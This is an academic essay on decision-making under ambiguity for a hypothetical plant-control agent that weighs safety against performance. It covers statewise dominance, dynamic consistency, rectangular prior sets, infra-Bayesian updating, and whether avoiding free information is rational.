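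Their monotonicity axiom compares prospects source by source. If each part of one prospect is at least as good as the matching part of another, the whole must be at least as good. The axiom does not apply when one prospect is better for safety and worse for performance, even if its total is higher in every state. An agent can therefore satisfy the axiom and still violate statewise dominance.

### Why separate sources can be safe

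One further condition rules out these violations when the agent adds its scores. If a value rises by the same amount in every state, its score must rise by that amount.

Suppose safety depends only on the valves, performance depends only on demand, and every combination of valve state and demand level can occur. Prospect X yields safety s(v) in valve state v and performance f(d) at demand level d, while Y yields s′(v) and f′(d). X has the higher total in every state if, for every v and d,

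- s(v) − s′(v) > f′(d) − f(d)

The left side is how much more safety X brings, and it depends only on the valves. The right side is how much less performance X brings, and it depends only on demand. Since any valve state can occur with any demand level, even the smallest gain in safety must exceed the largest loss of performance. So there is some number m between them. X is better than Y for safety by more than m in every valve state, and worse for performance by less than m at every demand level. (If m is negative, X gains in performance and may lose in safety.)

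Given the condition on constants, X's safety score is more than m higher than Y's, as long as an improvement in every state raises the score. X's performance score is less than m lower, so X has the higher total score. The argument also works if the agent trades safety for performance at some other fixed rate.

For example, suppose X yields 13 units of safety if the valves suit the software and 4 if they do not, while Y yields 10 and 0. X yields 6 units of performance if demand is high and 0 if it is low, while Y yields 8 and 2. X is better in all four combined states because it always yields at least 3 more units of safety than Y and only 2 fewer of performance. If the probabilities of suitable valves and of high demand can each range from 0.2 to 0.8, the maxmin score for safety is 5.8 for X and 2 for Y, and the maxmax score for performance is 4.8 for X and 6.8 for Y. X therefore has the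 higher total score, 10.6 against 8.8.

The condition on constants holds for maxmin, maxmax and the α-weighted mixtures of the two. It also holds for Buchak's rule if utility is linear in units of each value. It fails for the smooth model when φ is the square root for safety and the square for performance. Suppose the chance of suitable valves is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal weight on each, and the same is true of the chance of high demand.

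| Prospect | Safety (valves suit / do not) | Performance (high / low demand) | Safety score | Performance score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 105 / 5 | 200 / 100 | 50.5 | 153.0 | 203.5 |
| H | 200 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 148.5 | 58.3 | 206.8 |

The agent chooses H, although G's total is 5 units higher in every state, because it values the sure 100 units more as safety than as performance. The square-root function makes the agent less wary as its expected safety rises, so adding 100 sure units to a 100-unit safety bet raises the bet's score by 103.5. The squaring function makes the agent less hopeful as expected performance rises, so the same addition to a performance bet raises that bet's score by only 94.7. The agent still satisfies the source-by-source monotonicity of Cappelli and colleagues.

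A designer who wants a smooth model can avoid this by using the exponential φ that gives constant ambiguity aversion for safety, and its mirror image, φ(x) = e^(kx), for performance. With k = 0.01, a 100-unit bet scores 45.6 for safety and 54.4 for performance, and adding a constant raises either score by the same amount.

### One evaluation of the total

Maxmin on the valves and maxmax on demand look like two separate evaluations, but they amount to a single evaluation of the total. Let p be a chance of suitable valves and q a chance of high demand, and treat the two as independent. Then

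- min over p of E[safety] + max over q of E[performance] = min over p, max over q, of E[safety + performance]

Suppose a new project brings 10 units of safety if the valves suit it and 6 units of performance if demand is high. The agent uses a probability of 0.2 that the valves suit the project and 0.8 that demand is high.

| State | Chance used | Total units |
|---|---|---|
| Valves suit, demand high | 0.16 | 16 |
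| Valves suit, demand low | 0.04 | 10 |
| Valves do not suit, demand high | 0.64 | 6 |
| Valves do not suit, demand low | 0.16 | 0 |

The expected total is 6.8, the sum of the separate scores, 2 and 4.8. The control software had the same two scores, but no single distribution could produce both, because its safety and performance depended on the same valves. Here the agent is still using overall evaluation, because it can combine safety and performance in each state and then apply one rule to the totals, even though that rule treats the two sources of uncertainty differently.

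This does not contradict Mongin and Pivato's theorem, because safety must be the same at every level of demand and performance must be the same in every valve state, so neither can change in one state alone.

The agreement between separate and overall evaluation covers only prospects in which the sources contribute separately. Suppose a prospect pays 100 units if the valves suit it and demand is high, or if neither is the case. The rule just given scores it at 50. An agent that follows the two-stage approach and evaluates demand within each valve state is optimistic in each state about getting the level of demand that pays, so it scores the prospect at 80. If it evaluates the valves within each level of demand, it is pessimistic each time and scores the prospect at 20. All three methods respect dominance and score the project above at 6.8. The designer has to choose among them, and knowing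 how cautious the agent should be about each source is not enough to decide.

### When one unknown affects both values

The control software is different because the valves determine both its safety and its performance. Dominance therefore requires the agent to have the same attitude to uncertainty about the valves for both values. Otherwise the agent would again choose a performance bet over a slightly better safety bet.

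The next table compares the split agent with one that is pessimistic about the valves and optimistic about demand, whether safety or performance is at stake. Every prospect offers 10 units of safety and 6 of performance, but the prospects differ in what those units depend on.

| Condition for safety | Condition for performance | Split agent's score | Source-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valves suit | Demand high | 6.8 | 6.8 |
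| Valves suit | Valves suit | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Valves suit | Valves suit and demand high | 5.84 | 2.96 |
| Demand high | Valves suit | 6.8 | 9.2 |

In the second row, the source-based agent scores the control software at 3.2 because its pessimism about the valves now covers performance too, so it would choose the routine repair worth 5. In the third row, performance needs both good valves and high demand. The source-based agent remains hopeful about demand, but it assumes a 0.2 chance of good valves throughout.

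In the last row, safety depends on demand, perhaps because steady orders let the plant avoid dangerous restarts, and the source-based agent is optimistic about safety. It is cautious about safety only when safety depends on a source the designer has marked for caution, so the designer has to know in advance which sources can cause harm. The designer also has to accept that the agent will be equally wary of those sources when only performance depends on them.

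Cappelli and colleagues consider a similar overlap in finance. Their investor holds one asset in the eurozone and one in the United States, and a crisis in Asia could affect both. They suggest including the Asian market in the uncertainty about each asset, then calculating the two certainty equivalents as before. But an investor with different attitudes to the two assets would then treat the same Asian crisis in two ways. With maxmin for one asset and maxmax for the other, the investor could repeat the split agent's mistake whenever only the crisis mattered. To avoid this, the investor would need to treat Asia as a third source and have a separate attitude to it.

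### Who decides what counts as one source?

Cappelli and colleagues take the sources as given, and call this a limitation of their theory. Baillon and colleagues mostly do the same, much as consumer theory takes a list of goods as given, but they also offer a test for whether a source is uniform, meaning that the agent is equally averse to all of its events and equally sensitive to their likelihood.

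In an earlier paper, *Event Exchangeability* (2004), Chew and Sagi instead infer the sources from the agent's preferences. They call two events exchangeable if the agent never minds swapping what it would receive in one for what it would receive in the other. In their example, an urn holds 50 red balls and 50 that are blue or green in an unknown mix. An agent with Ellsberg's preferences will swap blue for green, but no set of red balls is exchangeable with either. Red therefore belongs to a different source from blue and green. A designer who sorted events by physical device would put all three in one source, because a single draw settles them.

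Inferring sources from preferences has a drawback for a designer who wants to keep values out of the definition, because the sources can then depend on the prize. Chew and Sagi point out that two ranges of temperature might be exchangeable when the prize is money but not when it is a picnic. Even if sources can depend on the prize like this, a designer can't rescue the split agent by counting "the valves as they affect safety" and "the valves as they affect performance" as two sources. The argument for separate sources requires that every combination of their states can occur, and the valves cannot suit the software for one purpose but not the other if both depend on the same fact.

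Even when every combination can occur, the agent may be treating closely related sources as if they were unrelated. Suppose safety depends on one valve and performance on another from the same batch, and the agent knows that the two valves differ in at most one case in a thousand. Prospect A yields 101 units of safety if the first valve is sound and 1 if it is not. Prospect B yields 100 units of performance if the second valve is sound and nothing if it is not. A doesn't dominate B, because B is better when only the second valve is sound. But A's expected total is at least 0.9 units higher, whatever the chance that a valve is sound. An agent that uses maxmin for the first valve and maxmax for the second still chooses B. It values A at 21, using a 0.2 chance that the first valve is sound, and B at 80, using a 0.8 chance that the second is. Both chances could be right only if the valves differed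 at least 60 per cent of the time.

This fault may be hard to detect from the agent's choices. According to *Uncertainty from the small to the large* (2021), an expected-utility maximiser's choices reveal how closely it thinks two small worlds are related if having one kind of prize changes how much the other is worth, but not if the utilities of the two kinds add up. The plant controller adds safety and performance, so the designer would have to inspect its beliefs directly. If the controller considered only joint distributions that fit the evidence about the batch, it would have to use nearly the same chance for both valves, and it would choose A.

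## Does the agent reverse its plans as it learns?

So far, every agent has made a single choice before learning anything. A plant controller would more often make a plan, read an inspection report and then decide whether to carry the plan out. If it abandons a plan that had already allowed for that report, it is dynamically inconsistent. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, pessimists and optimists are inconsistent in different cases, and the split agent is inconsistent in both.

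### One urn, two reversals

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If the ball is not yellow, the agent bets on red or black and wins 100 units for a correct bet. If the ball is yellow, the agent makes no bet and gets a prize set in advance at either 100 units or nothing. The agent knows all this before the draw and can plan its bet.

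Let b be the chance of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. On hearing "not yellow", the agent applies Bayes' rule to every prior, a method called full Bayesian updating:

- chance of red after the news = (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + b)

After the news, the chance of red ranges from 1/3, if the urn has 60 black balls, to 1, if it has none. The chance of black ranges from 0 to 2/3.

| Attitude | Prize if yellow | Plan to bet on red | Plan to bet on black | Red after "not yellow" | Black after "not yellow" |
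|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 100 | 33 | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| Pessimist | 0 | 33 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Optimist | 100 | 100 | 67 | 100 | 67 |
| Optimist | 0 | 33 | 67 | 100 | 67 |

In the first row, the pessimist plans to bet on black because black and yellow together have a known chance of two thirds. Learning that the ball is not yellow rules out the yellow prize, and the urn may have no black balls, so the pessimist switches to red. In the last row, the optimist plans to bet on black because there could be 60 black balls and there are only 30 red ones. Once it learns that the ball is not yellow, it can hope that the urn has no black balls, which would make red certain, so it also switches to red.

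The pessimist keeps its plan when yellow pays nothing and reverses it when yellow pays 100. The optimist does the opposite. The split agent reverses in the same case as the pessimist when the prizes are units of safety, and in the same case as the optimist when they are units of performance. An agent that is pessimistic about everything has only the pessimist's reversal.

### Why the conflict is general

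Any agent that makes Ellsberg's choices faces some conflict of this kind. Under consequentialism, the agent's bet after learning "not yellow" cannot depend on the yellow prize, which it can no longer win. Under dynamic consistency, the agent's plan must match that bet, so the plan cannot depend on the yellow prize either. This requirement on the plan is the sure-thing principle, which Ellsberg's choices violate.

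Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, point out that the argument also assumes the agent cares only about what its plan yields in each state, not about the order in which it learns things. An agent that also cares about the order can treat the bet with an interim announcement as a different bet from the one without it, but it then needs a reason why the announcement should matter in itself.

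Switching to maximum-likelihood updating does not remove the conflict. This rule treats the news as evidence about the priors and keeps only those that gave it the highest probability. A prior with 60 yellow balls made "not yellow" unlikely, so the agent discards it. Only the prior with no yellow balls remains, and it gives black a chance of two thirds. The pessimist then keeps its plan to bet on black when yellow pays 100, but drops its plan to bet on red when yellow pays nothing. The optimist also avoids its earlier reversal but makes the other one.

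Kovach (2022), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, proposes a compromise: the agent keeps each prior that assigned the news at least a fixed fraction of the highest probability any prior assigned it. Cheng (2021), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, instead moves the whole set of priors part of the way towards those that assigned the news the highest probability, which has the same effect in this urn. After the news, the pessimist still bets on red if the fraction is below one half and bets on black if it is above, whatever yellow would have paid. At exactly one half, it values both bets at 33 and has no preference. The optimist's threshold is also one half.

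Kovach considers some reversals reasonable. In one of his examples, a saver called Kate consults three experts about the economy, then learns that unemployment has risen, which one of them had thought unlikely. She may reasonably trust that expert less, and her ranking of investments may change as a result. But this doesn't justify the reversals in the table, because under full Bayesian updating the agent keeps every prior and draws no conclusion about which to trust.

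### Rectangular prior sets

An agent that expects to learn things in a particular order can be consistent for that order and still be sensitive to ambiguity. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, prove that a maxmin agent is dynamically consistent for a given order of learning exactly when it updates every prior by Bayes' rule and its prior set is *rectangular* for that order. A designer can check the urn's prior set in three steps:

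1. *Chances of the news*: find every probability that some prior gives to "not yellow". These run from 1/3 to 1.
2. *Chances after the news*: find every probability that some updated prior gives to red. These also run from 1/3 to 1.
3. *Combinations*: pair each number from the first step with each number from the second. The set is rectangular if it already contains a prior for every pair.

The urn's set fails at the third step. Every prior in it gives red an overall chance of 1/3, so a prior that makes "not yellow" certain must still give red a chance of 1/3 after the news. A rectangular set would also contain a prior that makes both "not yellow" and red certain. Another of its priors would give "not yellow" a chance of 1/3 and red a chance of 1/3 given "not yellow", which makes red's overall chance only 1/9. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro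 and Santos, 2020) works out the whole enlarged set for an equivalent problem, in which the three colours are replaced by low, medium and high sensitivity of the climate to carbon dioxide.

With a rectangular set, the agent can calculate its scores backwards from the end:

- score before the news = the minimum, over the chances of the news, of the expected score after the news

An optimist uses the maximum where the pessimist uses the minimum. Either agent plans with the same scores it will use later, so it has no reason to change its mind. In the urn example, the pessimist will score red at 33 and black at 0 after learning that the ball is not yellow. With the enlarged set, it gives them the same scores before learning this if yellow pays 100, so it plans to bet on red. The optimist also plans to bet on red, whatever yellow pays.

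Enlarging the set removes both reversals, but it also removes Ellsberg's choices and makes the agent ignore the known chances. Suppose the agent must choose beforehand between a bet on red, with a known chance of one third, and a bet on "black or yellow", with a known chance of two thirds. With the enlarged set, the pessimist scores these bets at 11 and 0, and the optimist scores them at 100 and 89, so both choose red even though it is less likely to win. Bastianello and colleagues see this as a response to ambiguity added by the order of learning. They also quote a different view from Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, who find dynamic consistency compelling only when ambiguity plays no part in the comparison. Epstein and Schneider conclude from the urn that ambiguity makes dynamic consistency problematic in some settings.

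They consider rectangularity unproblematic where an agent naturally forms beliefs one step at a time. In their example, a quantity goes up or down by one unit each period, and the agent knows only that the chance of a rise lies in some interval. If that interval applies in every period, regardless of past moves, the prior set is rectangular from the start. Machina and Siniscalchi give a case in which the agent also still makes Ellsberg's choices. A fair coin decides which pair of bets on the urn the agent will face, and it learns the result before betting. The agent learns nothing from the coin about the mix of black and yellow, so the hedge between them remains intact.

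Rectangularity depends on what the agent expects to learn. If someone were going to announce whether the ball was red, the urn's original prior set would already be rectangular. A designer must therefore know the order of learning in advance, or enlarge the set to suit each new order. One could defend this restriction by arguing that dynamic consistency should apply only to news the agent expects, not to every decision tree a theorist can draw. On that view, an agent isn't at fault for reversing a plan when it gets news it had never considered. But in the urn example, the agent expects the announcement that leads it to reverse its plan, so the reversal is still a failure.

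A designer who wants something milder than maxmin has fewer options. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) derives a similar condition for the smooth model. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2026) extends rectangularity to a wide class of preferences over streams of outcomes. It shows that if such an agent respects statewise dominance and can work backwards in this way, adding a constant to every outcome must raise its score by the same constant. This condition, which also made it safe to add the scores of separate sources, rules out the square-root φ.

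### Why the sum still reverses

If a designer gave the split agent a rectangular prior set, its pessimistic score for safety and its optimistic score for performance would each be consistent over time, but their sum would not be.

The simplest example uses two prospects. Prospect A gives 101 units of safety in state 1 and 1 unit in state 2, while prospect B gives 100 units of performance in state 1 and nothing in state 2. Suppose an inspection will reveal the state. The agent's set of priors, in which the probability of state 1 ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, is rectangular for this news because the inspection leaves no uncertainty about the state.

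| | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the inspection | 21 | 80 | B |
| After learning it is state 1 | 101 | 100 | A |
| After learning it is state 2 | 1 | 0 | A |

The agent prefers B now, although it knows that it will prefer A whatever the inspection finds. Working backwards fails because the agent gives state 1 a probability of 0.2 when working back from A's safety and 0.8 when working back from B's performance. Rectangularity guarantees that each calculation fits some prior in the set, but the two calculations may need different priors.

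Bastianello and colleagues point out that an ordinary pessimist can also regret its choice whatever it learns. Suppose that in the urn, yellow pays 101 to an agent that planned red and 100 to one that planned black. The pessimist still plans black, because its worst-case expected payoff is 67 for black and 33 for red. If it then learns that the ball is yellow, it wishes it had planned red, and if it learns that the ball is not yellow, it prefers red. Enlarging the pessimist's prior set fixes this, because it then plans red from the start. The same change doesn't help the split agent, because it only moves the agent's two attitudes further apart.

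Once the agent knows the state, it ranks prospects by their outcomes in that state. Dynamic consistency at that step is therefore equivalent to statewise dominance, and any agent that violates dominance will reverse its plans when it learns the state. So under the conditions of Mongin and Pivato's theorem, only an expected-utility maximiser can both rank prospects value by value and avoid such reversals.

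The source-based agent, which is pessimistic about the valves and optimistic about demand, does better when safety depends only on the valves and performance only on demand. If it learns about the valves first, it will know its safety exactly and keep its optimistic estimate of performance. Before learning anything, it scores a plan by the lowest expected value of the sum of these two, so it is consistent. It is also consistent if it learns about demand first.

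The order in which the agent learns about the sources of uncertainty matters only when they interact. One earlier prospect paid 100 units if the valves suited it and demand was high, or if neither was the case. Three methods of scoring gave it 50, 80 and 20. If the agent will learn about the valves first, it will then score the prospect at 80 whatever it learns, so only the second method is consistent with that later score. Only the third method is consistent if the agent will learn about demand first. A designer who knows what the agent will learn first therefore has a reason to choose one method over the others.

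### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

If a designer cannot remove a reversal, the agent needs a policy for dealing with it. Machina and Siniscalchi add an earlier choice to the urn. Before the draw, the agent can either stop and take a known 50 per cent chance of 100 units, or continue to the draw and the bet. When yellow pays 100, the pessimist scores stopping at 50, continuing and betting on black at 67, and continuing and betting on red at 33. The optimist gives the same three scores when yellow pays nothing. In these cases, both agents would bet on red after learning that the ball is not yellow.

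A naive agent continues, meaning to bet on black, and then bets on red. It ends up with a plan that it scored at 33 and would have rejected at the outset. A sophisticated agent foresees the switch, so it treats continuing as worth 33 and stops. At each decision, it picks the best plan among those it will carry out. This approach goes back to Robert Strotz in 1956, and Siniscalchi developed it for ambiguity. The sophisticated agent always follows its plan, but it gives up a plan worth 67 for one worth 50. It may even prefer not to hear whether the ball is yellow. A resolute agent continues and bets on black, even though it prefers red by then.

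The split agent can face a similar choice between A and B. Suppose it can commit to B today or wait for the inspection and then choose.

| Way of choosing | In the urn | Score beforehand | In the plant | Units in states 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Continues, then bets on red | 33 | Waits, then takes A | 101 and 1 |
| Sophisticated | Stops | 50 | Commits to B today | 100 and 0 |
| Resolute | Continues, then bets on black | 67 | Takes B | 100 and 0 |

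The naive agent does worst in the urn example by its original standard, but in the plant example it gets one more unit than the other agents in either state. The sophisticated agent expects that it would choose A after the inspection. It scores that choice at only 21 today, so it commits to B beforehand. An agent that plans ahead or sticks to its plan keeps to its original ranking, which is mistaken in the plant example.

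### Honouring the plan

Some theorists defend resolute choice as reasonable. In 1989, Mark Machina objected to consequentialism, the assumption that an agent should ignore outcomes that can no longer occur. He was writing about choice with known odds, but his argument also applies to ambiguity. Black was a good bet because it complemented yellow, and an agent that cares about such relations between events can keep caring about them after one of the events fails to occur. So the pessimist may bet on black after learning "not yellow" if yellow would have paid 100, and on red if yellow would have paid nothing. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that later choices may properly depend on earlier ones in this way. Both give up consequentialism to keep dynamic consistency and Ellsberg's choices.

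Hanany and Klibanoff build this idea into the way a maxmin agent updates its beliefs. They require that the plan it chose remains at least as good as any available alternative with the same results in the cases the news has excluded. To achieve this, the agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of its priors. When yellow pays 100, the pessimist can keep the priors with at least as many black balls as red. After the news, it scores black at 50 and red at 33, so it carries out its plan. When yellow pays nothing, it keeps the priors with at least as many red balls as black, and bets on red. (It has to drop some priors even then. With all of them, it would score a coin toss between the two bets at 50 after the news, and would abandon red for the coin.)

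The priors the pessimist keeps also depend on its other options. Hanany and Klibanoff add a third option that pays the same on red as on the unknown colour. Suppose that in this urn it pays 60 on either red or black, and the same as the other bets on yellow. The pessimist's plans don't change, but to stick to them it must now give its planned bet a higher chance of winning. If yellow pays nothing, it has to give red a chance of at least 0.6 after the news. If yellow pays 100, it has to give black at least 0.6, and so red at most 0.4. These two sets of beliefs do not overlap, even though the urn and the news are the same in both cases.

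Hanany and Klibanoff prove that some such dependence is unavoidable, because no rule that ignores the available options meets their requirement for all maxmin preferences. Even a rule that considers those options cannot preserve the agent's whole ranking of them. When the prior set is rectangular for the news, though, the most inclusive version of their rule keeps every prior. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2009) extends the approach to other models of ambiguity aversion, and *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) supplies algorithms that make it practical.

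Machina and Siniscalchi find it odd that, as a result, how ambiguity-averse the agent seems after the news depends on prizes it can no longer win, even though ambiguity is supposed to be a matter of information. This would also make a plant controller harder to supervise. An engineer who knew all its evidence and present options could not predict its choice without also knowing what it would have gained if the news had been different.

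For A and B, this kind of updating cannot help the split agent. Once the inspection reveals state 1, every updated prior gives that state a probability of 1, so A is better however many priors the agent drops. The agent could carry out B only by acting against its updated preferences.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism gives an agent a systematic way to stick to its plans. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing the theory in 2020. It is meant for agents in a world too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. Like maxmin, it ranks policies by their lowest expected value over a set, but each member of the set pairs a probability distribution with a number called an offset, which represents value from branches the agent has already ruled out.

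Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the update. When news arrives, the agent restricts each distribution to the branches that remain possible. It calculates what the excluded branches would have contributed to the expected payoff and adds that to the offset. It then rescales the whole set, which does not change the ranking of its options. Before rescaling,

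- score after the news = the minimum, over the set, of [expected payoff from remaining branches + offset]

The expected payoff in this formula is still weighted by the chance of reaching the remaining branches. If yellow would have paid 100 in the urn, a prior that gives black a chance of b has an offset of 100 × (2/3 − b) after "not yellow". A bet on black adds 100 × b, so the sum is 67 for every prior. A bet on red adds 33, and the sum falls to 33 when b is 2/3. The pessimist therefore still prefers black. If yellow would have paid nothing, every offset is zero and the pessimist prefers red, because the worst case is 33 for red and 0 for black. It gives up consequentialism, as Machina's agent does, but because it keeps the offsets, it doesn't have to store the whole decision tree.

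Infra-Bayesianism is pessimistic throughout. A designer could try to adapt it to the split agent by giving performance its own set and taking the maximum over that set. This would remove both reversals in the urn example, but the agent would also stick with B. After learning that it is in state 1, it would value switching to A at 0.2 × 101 = 20.2 and staying with B at 0.8 × 100 = 80, so it would reject A even though it knew A was better.

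Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It stores only the corner points of its set, because the others are never needed to find the minimum. Its tasks are single choices, most repeated many times, so they test the caution the theory prescribes but not its protection against plan reversals. The researchers checked the agent on ordinary "bandit" problems, in which a player repeatedly picks one of two arms with unknown chances of reward. When its set had only one member, the agent behaved exactly like a standard Bayesian agent.

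In a second test, the chance of reward could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for one arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. Its worst-case regret, the largest shortfall from the best possible policy, was lower than that of the Bayesian agents it was compared with. But each of those agents was certain of one extreme pair of chances, and a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

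In the most informative test, the agent chose between two arms, one of which could be a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 unit with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the arm with the better odds also had a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 units. The infra-Bayesian agent learned about the arms by Bayes' rule, but it did not assign a probability to the world being risky and instead assumed the worst. The Bayesian agents in the table chose whichever arm had the higher expected reward.

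| Chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian that correctly expected danger, and far better than one that wrongly expected safety. When almost every world was safe, its median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times that of the Bayesian with the correct prior. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret on average, so 39.6 is equivalent to 99 such pulls. The agent had learned which arm gave more reward but avoided it, because in a risky world that arm would have been the trap.

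## Would the agent pay to avoid free information, and is that irrational?

A sophisticated ambiguity-averse agent foresees how news will change its choices, so it may prefer not to hear the news. In the three-colour urn, it would pay not to learn whether the ball is yellow. An expected-utility maximiser would never pay to avoid free information, and economists disagree about whether doing so counts against ambiguity aversion.

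### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected-utility maximiser never lowers its expected utility by looking at free evidence before it chooses. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

Suppose a controller can install a new pump, worth 10 units if it suits the plant's valves and nothing if it doesn't, or carry out a repair worth 5 units. The pump has an even chance of suiting the valves, so an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent. A free test has these chances:

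| | Pump suits | Pump does not suit |
|---|---|---|
| Test passed | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Test failed | 0.2 | 0.4 |

After a pass, the pump is suitable with probability 0.75, so installing it is worth 7.5 and the agent does so. After a failure, installing it is worth only 3.3, so the agent repairs instead, which is worth 5. Looking at the test is therefore worth 0.4 × 7.5 + 0.6 × 5 = 6, one unit more than choosing without it.

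For the general proof, let v(X, e) be the part of option X's expected utility that comes from the states in which the agent finds e:

- value with the evidence = the sum, over findings e, of the highest v(X, e) that any option offers
- value without the evidence = the highest total, over options X, of v(X, e) added up across all findings

The first figure can't be lower, because an agent that looks could always pick the same option whatever it found.

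Good also assumed that the agent updates by Bayes' rule, that looking does not affect the states, and that the possible findings do not overlap. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, describe a case in which the findings do overlap. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point to any of 60 positions, and a glance shows its position only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, the agent learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and two of those are even. A glance therefore always makes the wrong answer to "odd or even?" look twice as likely as the right one. If a bet on either answer costs 60 cents and pays a dollar, an agent that would otherwise buy neither bet will buy the losing one after looking. The example requires an agent that cannot tell exactly what evidence it has received, and some philosophers think such an agent is impossible.

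Good's proof assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, which an ambiguity-averse agent does not do. The proof works by valuing each finding separately and adding up the results, which requires the sure-thing principle. The pessimist's reason to bet on black depends on what yellow would pay, so the choices that look best after each finding may not together form the plan that looked best beforehand.

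### The price of not knowing

When yellow pays 100 in the urn, the pessimist plans to bet on black, which it scores at 67. After hearing "not yellow", it would switch to red, which it scores at only 33 beforehand. A sophisticated pessimist would therefore give up to 33 units to bet without hearing the news.

| Agent | Prize if yellow | Score without the news | Score with the news | Most it would pay not to know |
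|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 100 | 67 | 33 | 33 |
| Pessimist | 0 | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| Optimist | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Optimist | 0 | 67 | 33 | 33 |

The split agent would pay in the pessimist's case when the prizes are units of safety, and in the optimist's case when they are units of performance. A resolute agent would pay nothing, because it trusts itself to keep its plan. A naive agent would also pay nothing, because it doesn't foresee the reversal.

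### Sunk costs

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), an earlier version of their critique, Al-Najjar and Weinstein proposed a test for whether Ellsberg's choices are rational. The choices are irrational if the agent would be embarrassed by them after someone explained what they imply, without giving it any new information about the world. They thought the choices look reasonable only until one follows them through a sequence of decisions.

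Al-Najjar and Weinstein use an example about sunk costs to criticize the resolute agent. Suppose that before the draw, the pessimist can pay 30 units to raise the yellow prize from nothing to 100. If it pays and plans to bet on black, its score is 67 − 30 = 37, compared with 33 if it doesn't pay and bets on red. So it pays and, on learning that the ball is not yellow, bets on black. If the price had been 40 units, it would not have paid, and it would have bet on red after the same news. By the time it bets, it can neither recover the fee nor win the yellow prize, so the two cases no longer differ in any way that matters to the choice. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that ignoring such costs is one of the first lessons in an economics course.

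Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the fee only determines which plan the agent makes at the start. An agent given the yellow prize for free and an agent without it would bet differently after the same news, although neither had paid anything. He sees no contradiction in this, because anyone who gives up consequentialism has already accepted that lost prizes can matter.

Siniscalchi still dislikes the result, and gives an example he finds more convincing. An urn of 90 balls holds 30 red, at most 30 black and the rest yellow. If yellow pays, betting on black is among the pessimistic agent's best plans. To carry it out after learning "not yellow", the agent must consider black at least as likely as red, which is true only under the prior with 30 balls of each colour. Under Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, the agent drops every other prior and bets as if it knew the odds.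 If yellow pays nothing, it keeps every prior. The same news removes all the ambiguity in one case and leaves it in the other. Siniscalchi concludes that the agent gives up a lot for dynamic consistency, so he and his opponents nearly agree about resolute agents.

### Is it information that the agent dislikes?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein criticize sophisticated agents for refusing free information. They compare such an agent to a statistician who chooses not to look at all the data. They find this especially strange under ambiguity, because the usual justification for ambiguity aversion is a lack of reliable information, which should make the agent want information more.

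Siniscalchi denies that the refusal shows any dislike of information. An agent that declines the news gives up information, but it also commits itself to betting according to its present preferences rather than the ones it would have after hearing the news. Similarly, someone who prefers an even chance of $10 to a sure $2 need not enjoy risk, because the gamble also has a higher average payoff. A test of whether the pessimist dislikes information itself would have to offer it the news together with the power to bind itself to a plan. It would then have no reason to refuse, since it could bind itself to bet on black whatever it heard.

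In the original example, the news is useless even to an agent that can commit, because the agent makes no choice when the ball is yellow. Siniscalchi therefore changes the bets so that one pays 100 on red or yellow and the other pays 100 on black only. Without the news, the pessimist takes the first bet and scores it at 33. If it could commit, it would take the black bet on hearing "not yellow" and the first bet on hearing "yellow". It would then win on black or yellow, which it scores at 67, so the news would be worth 33 units to it. If it can't commit, it will take the first bet after "not yellow" too, and its score falls back to 33. The news is then worth nothing to it, so it wouldn't pay to hear the news or to avoid it.

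Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already considered this defence. They argue that a smoker who throws away her cigarettes is guarding against a craving she cannot reason away, and that a player in a game may commit to a move to influence an opponent. An ambiguity-averse agent, they say, guards only against its own way of thinking about uncertainty, which it is free to change. Siniscalchi answers that their own test is whether preferences survive reflection. If the agent has reflected and kept its preferences, he argues, a critic who still objects is expressing a personal taste for dynamic consistency. He also doubts that anyone can draw a principled line between cravings an agent must live with and preferences it ought to revise.

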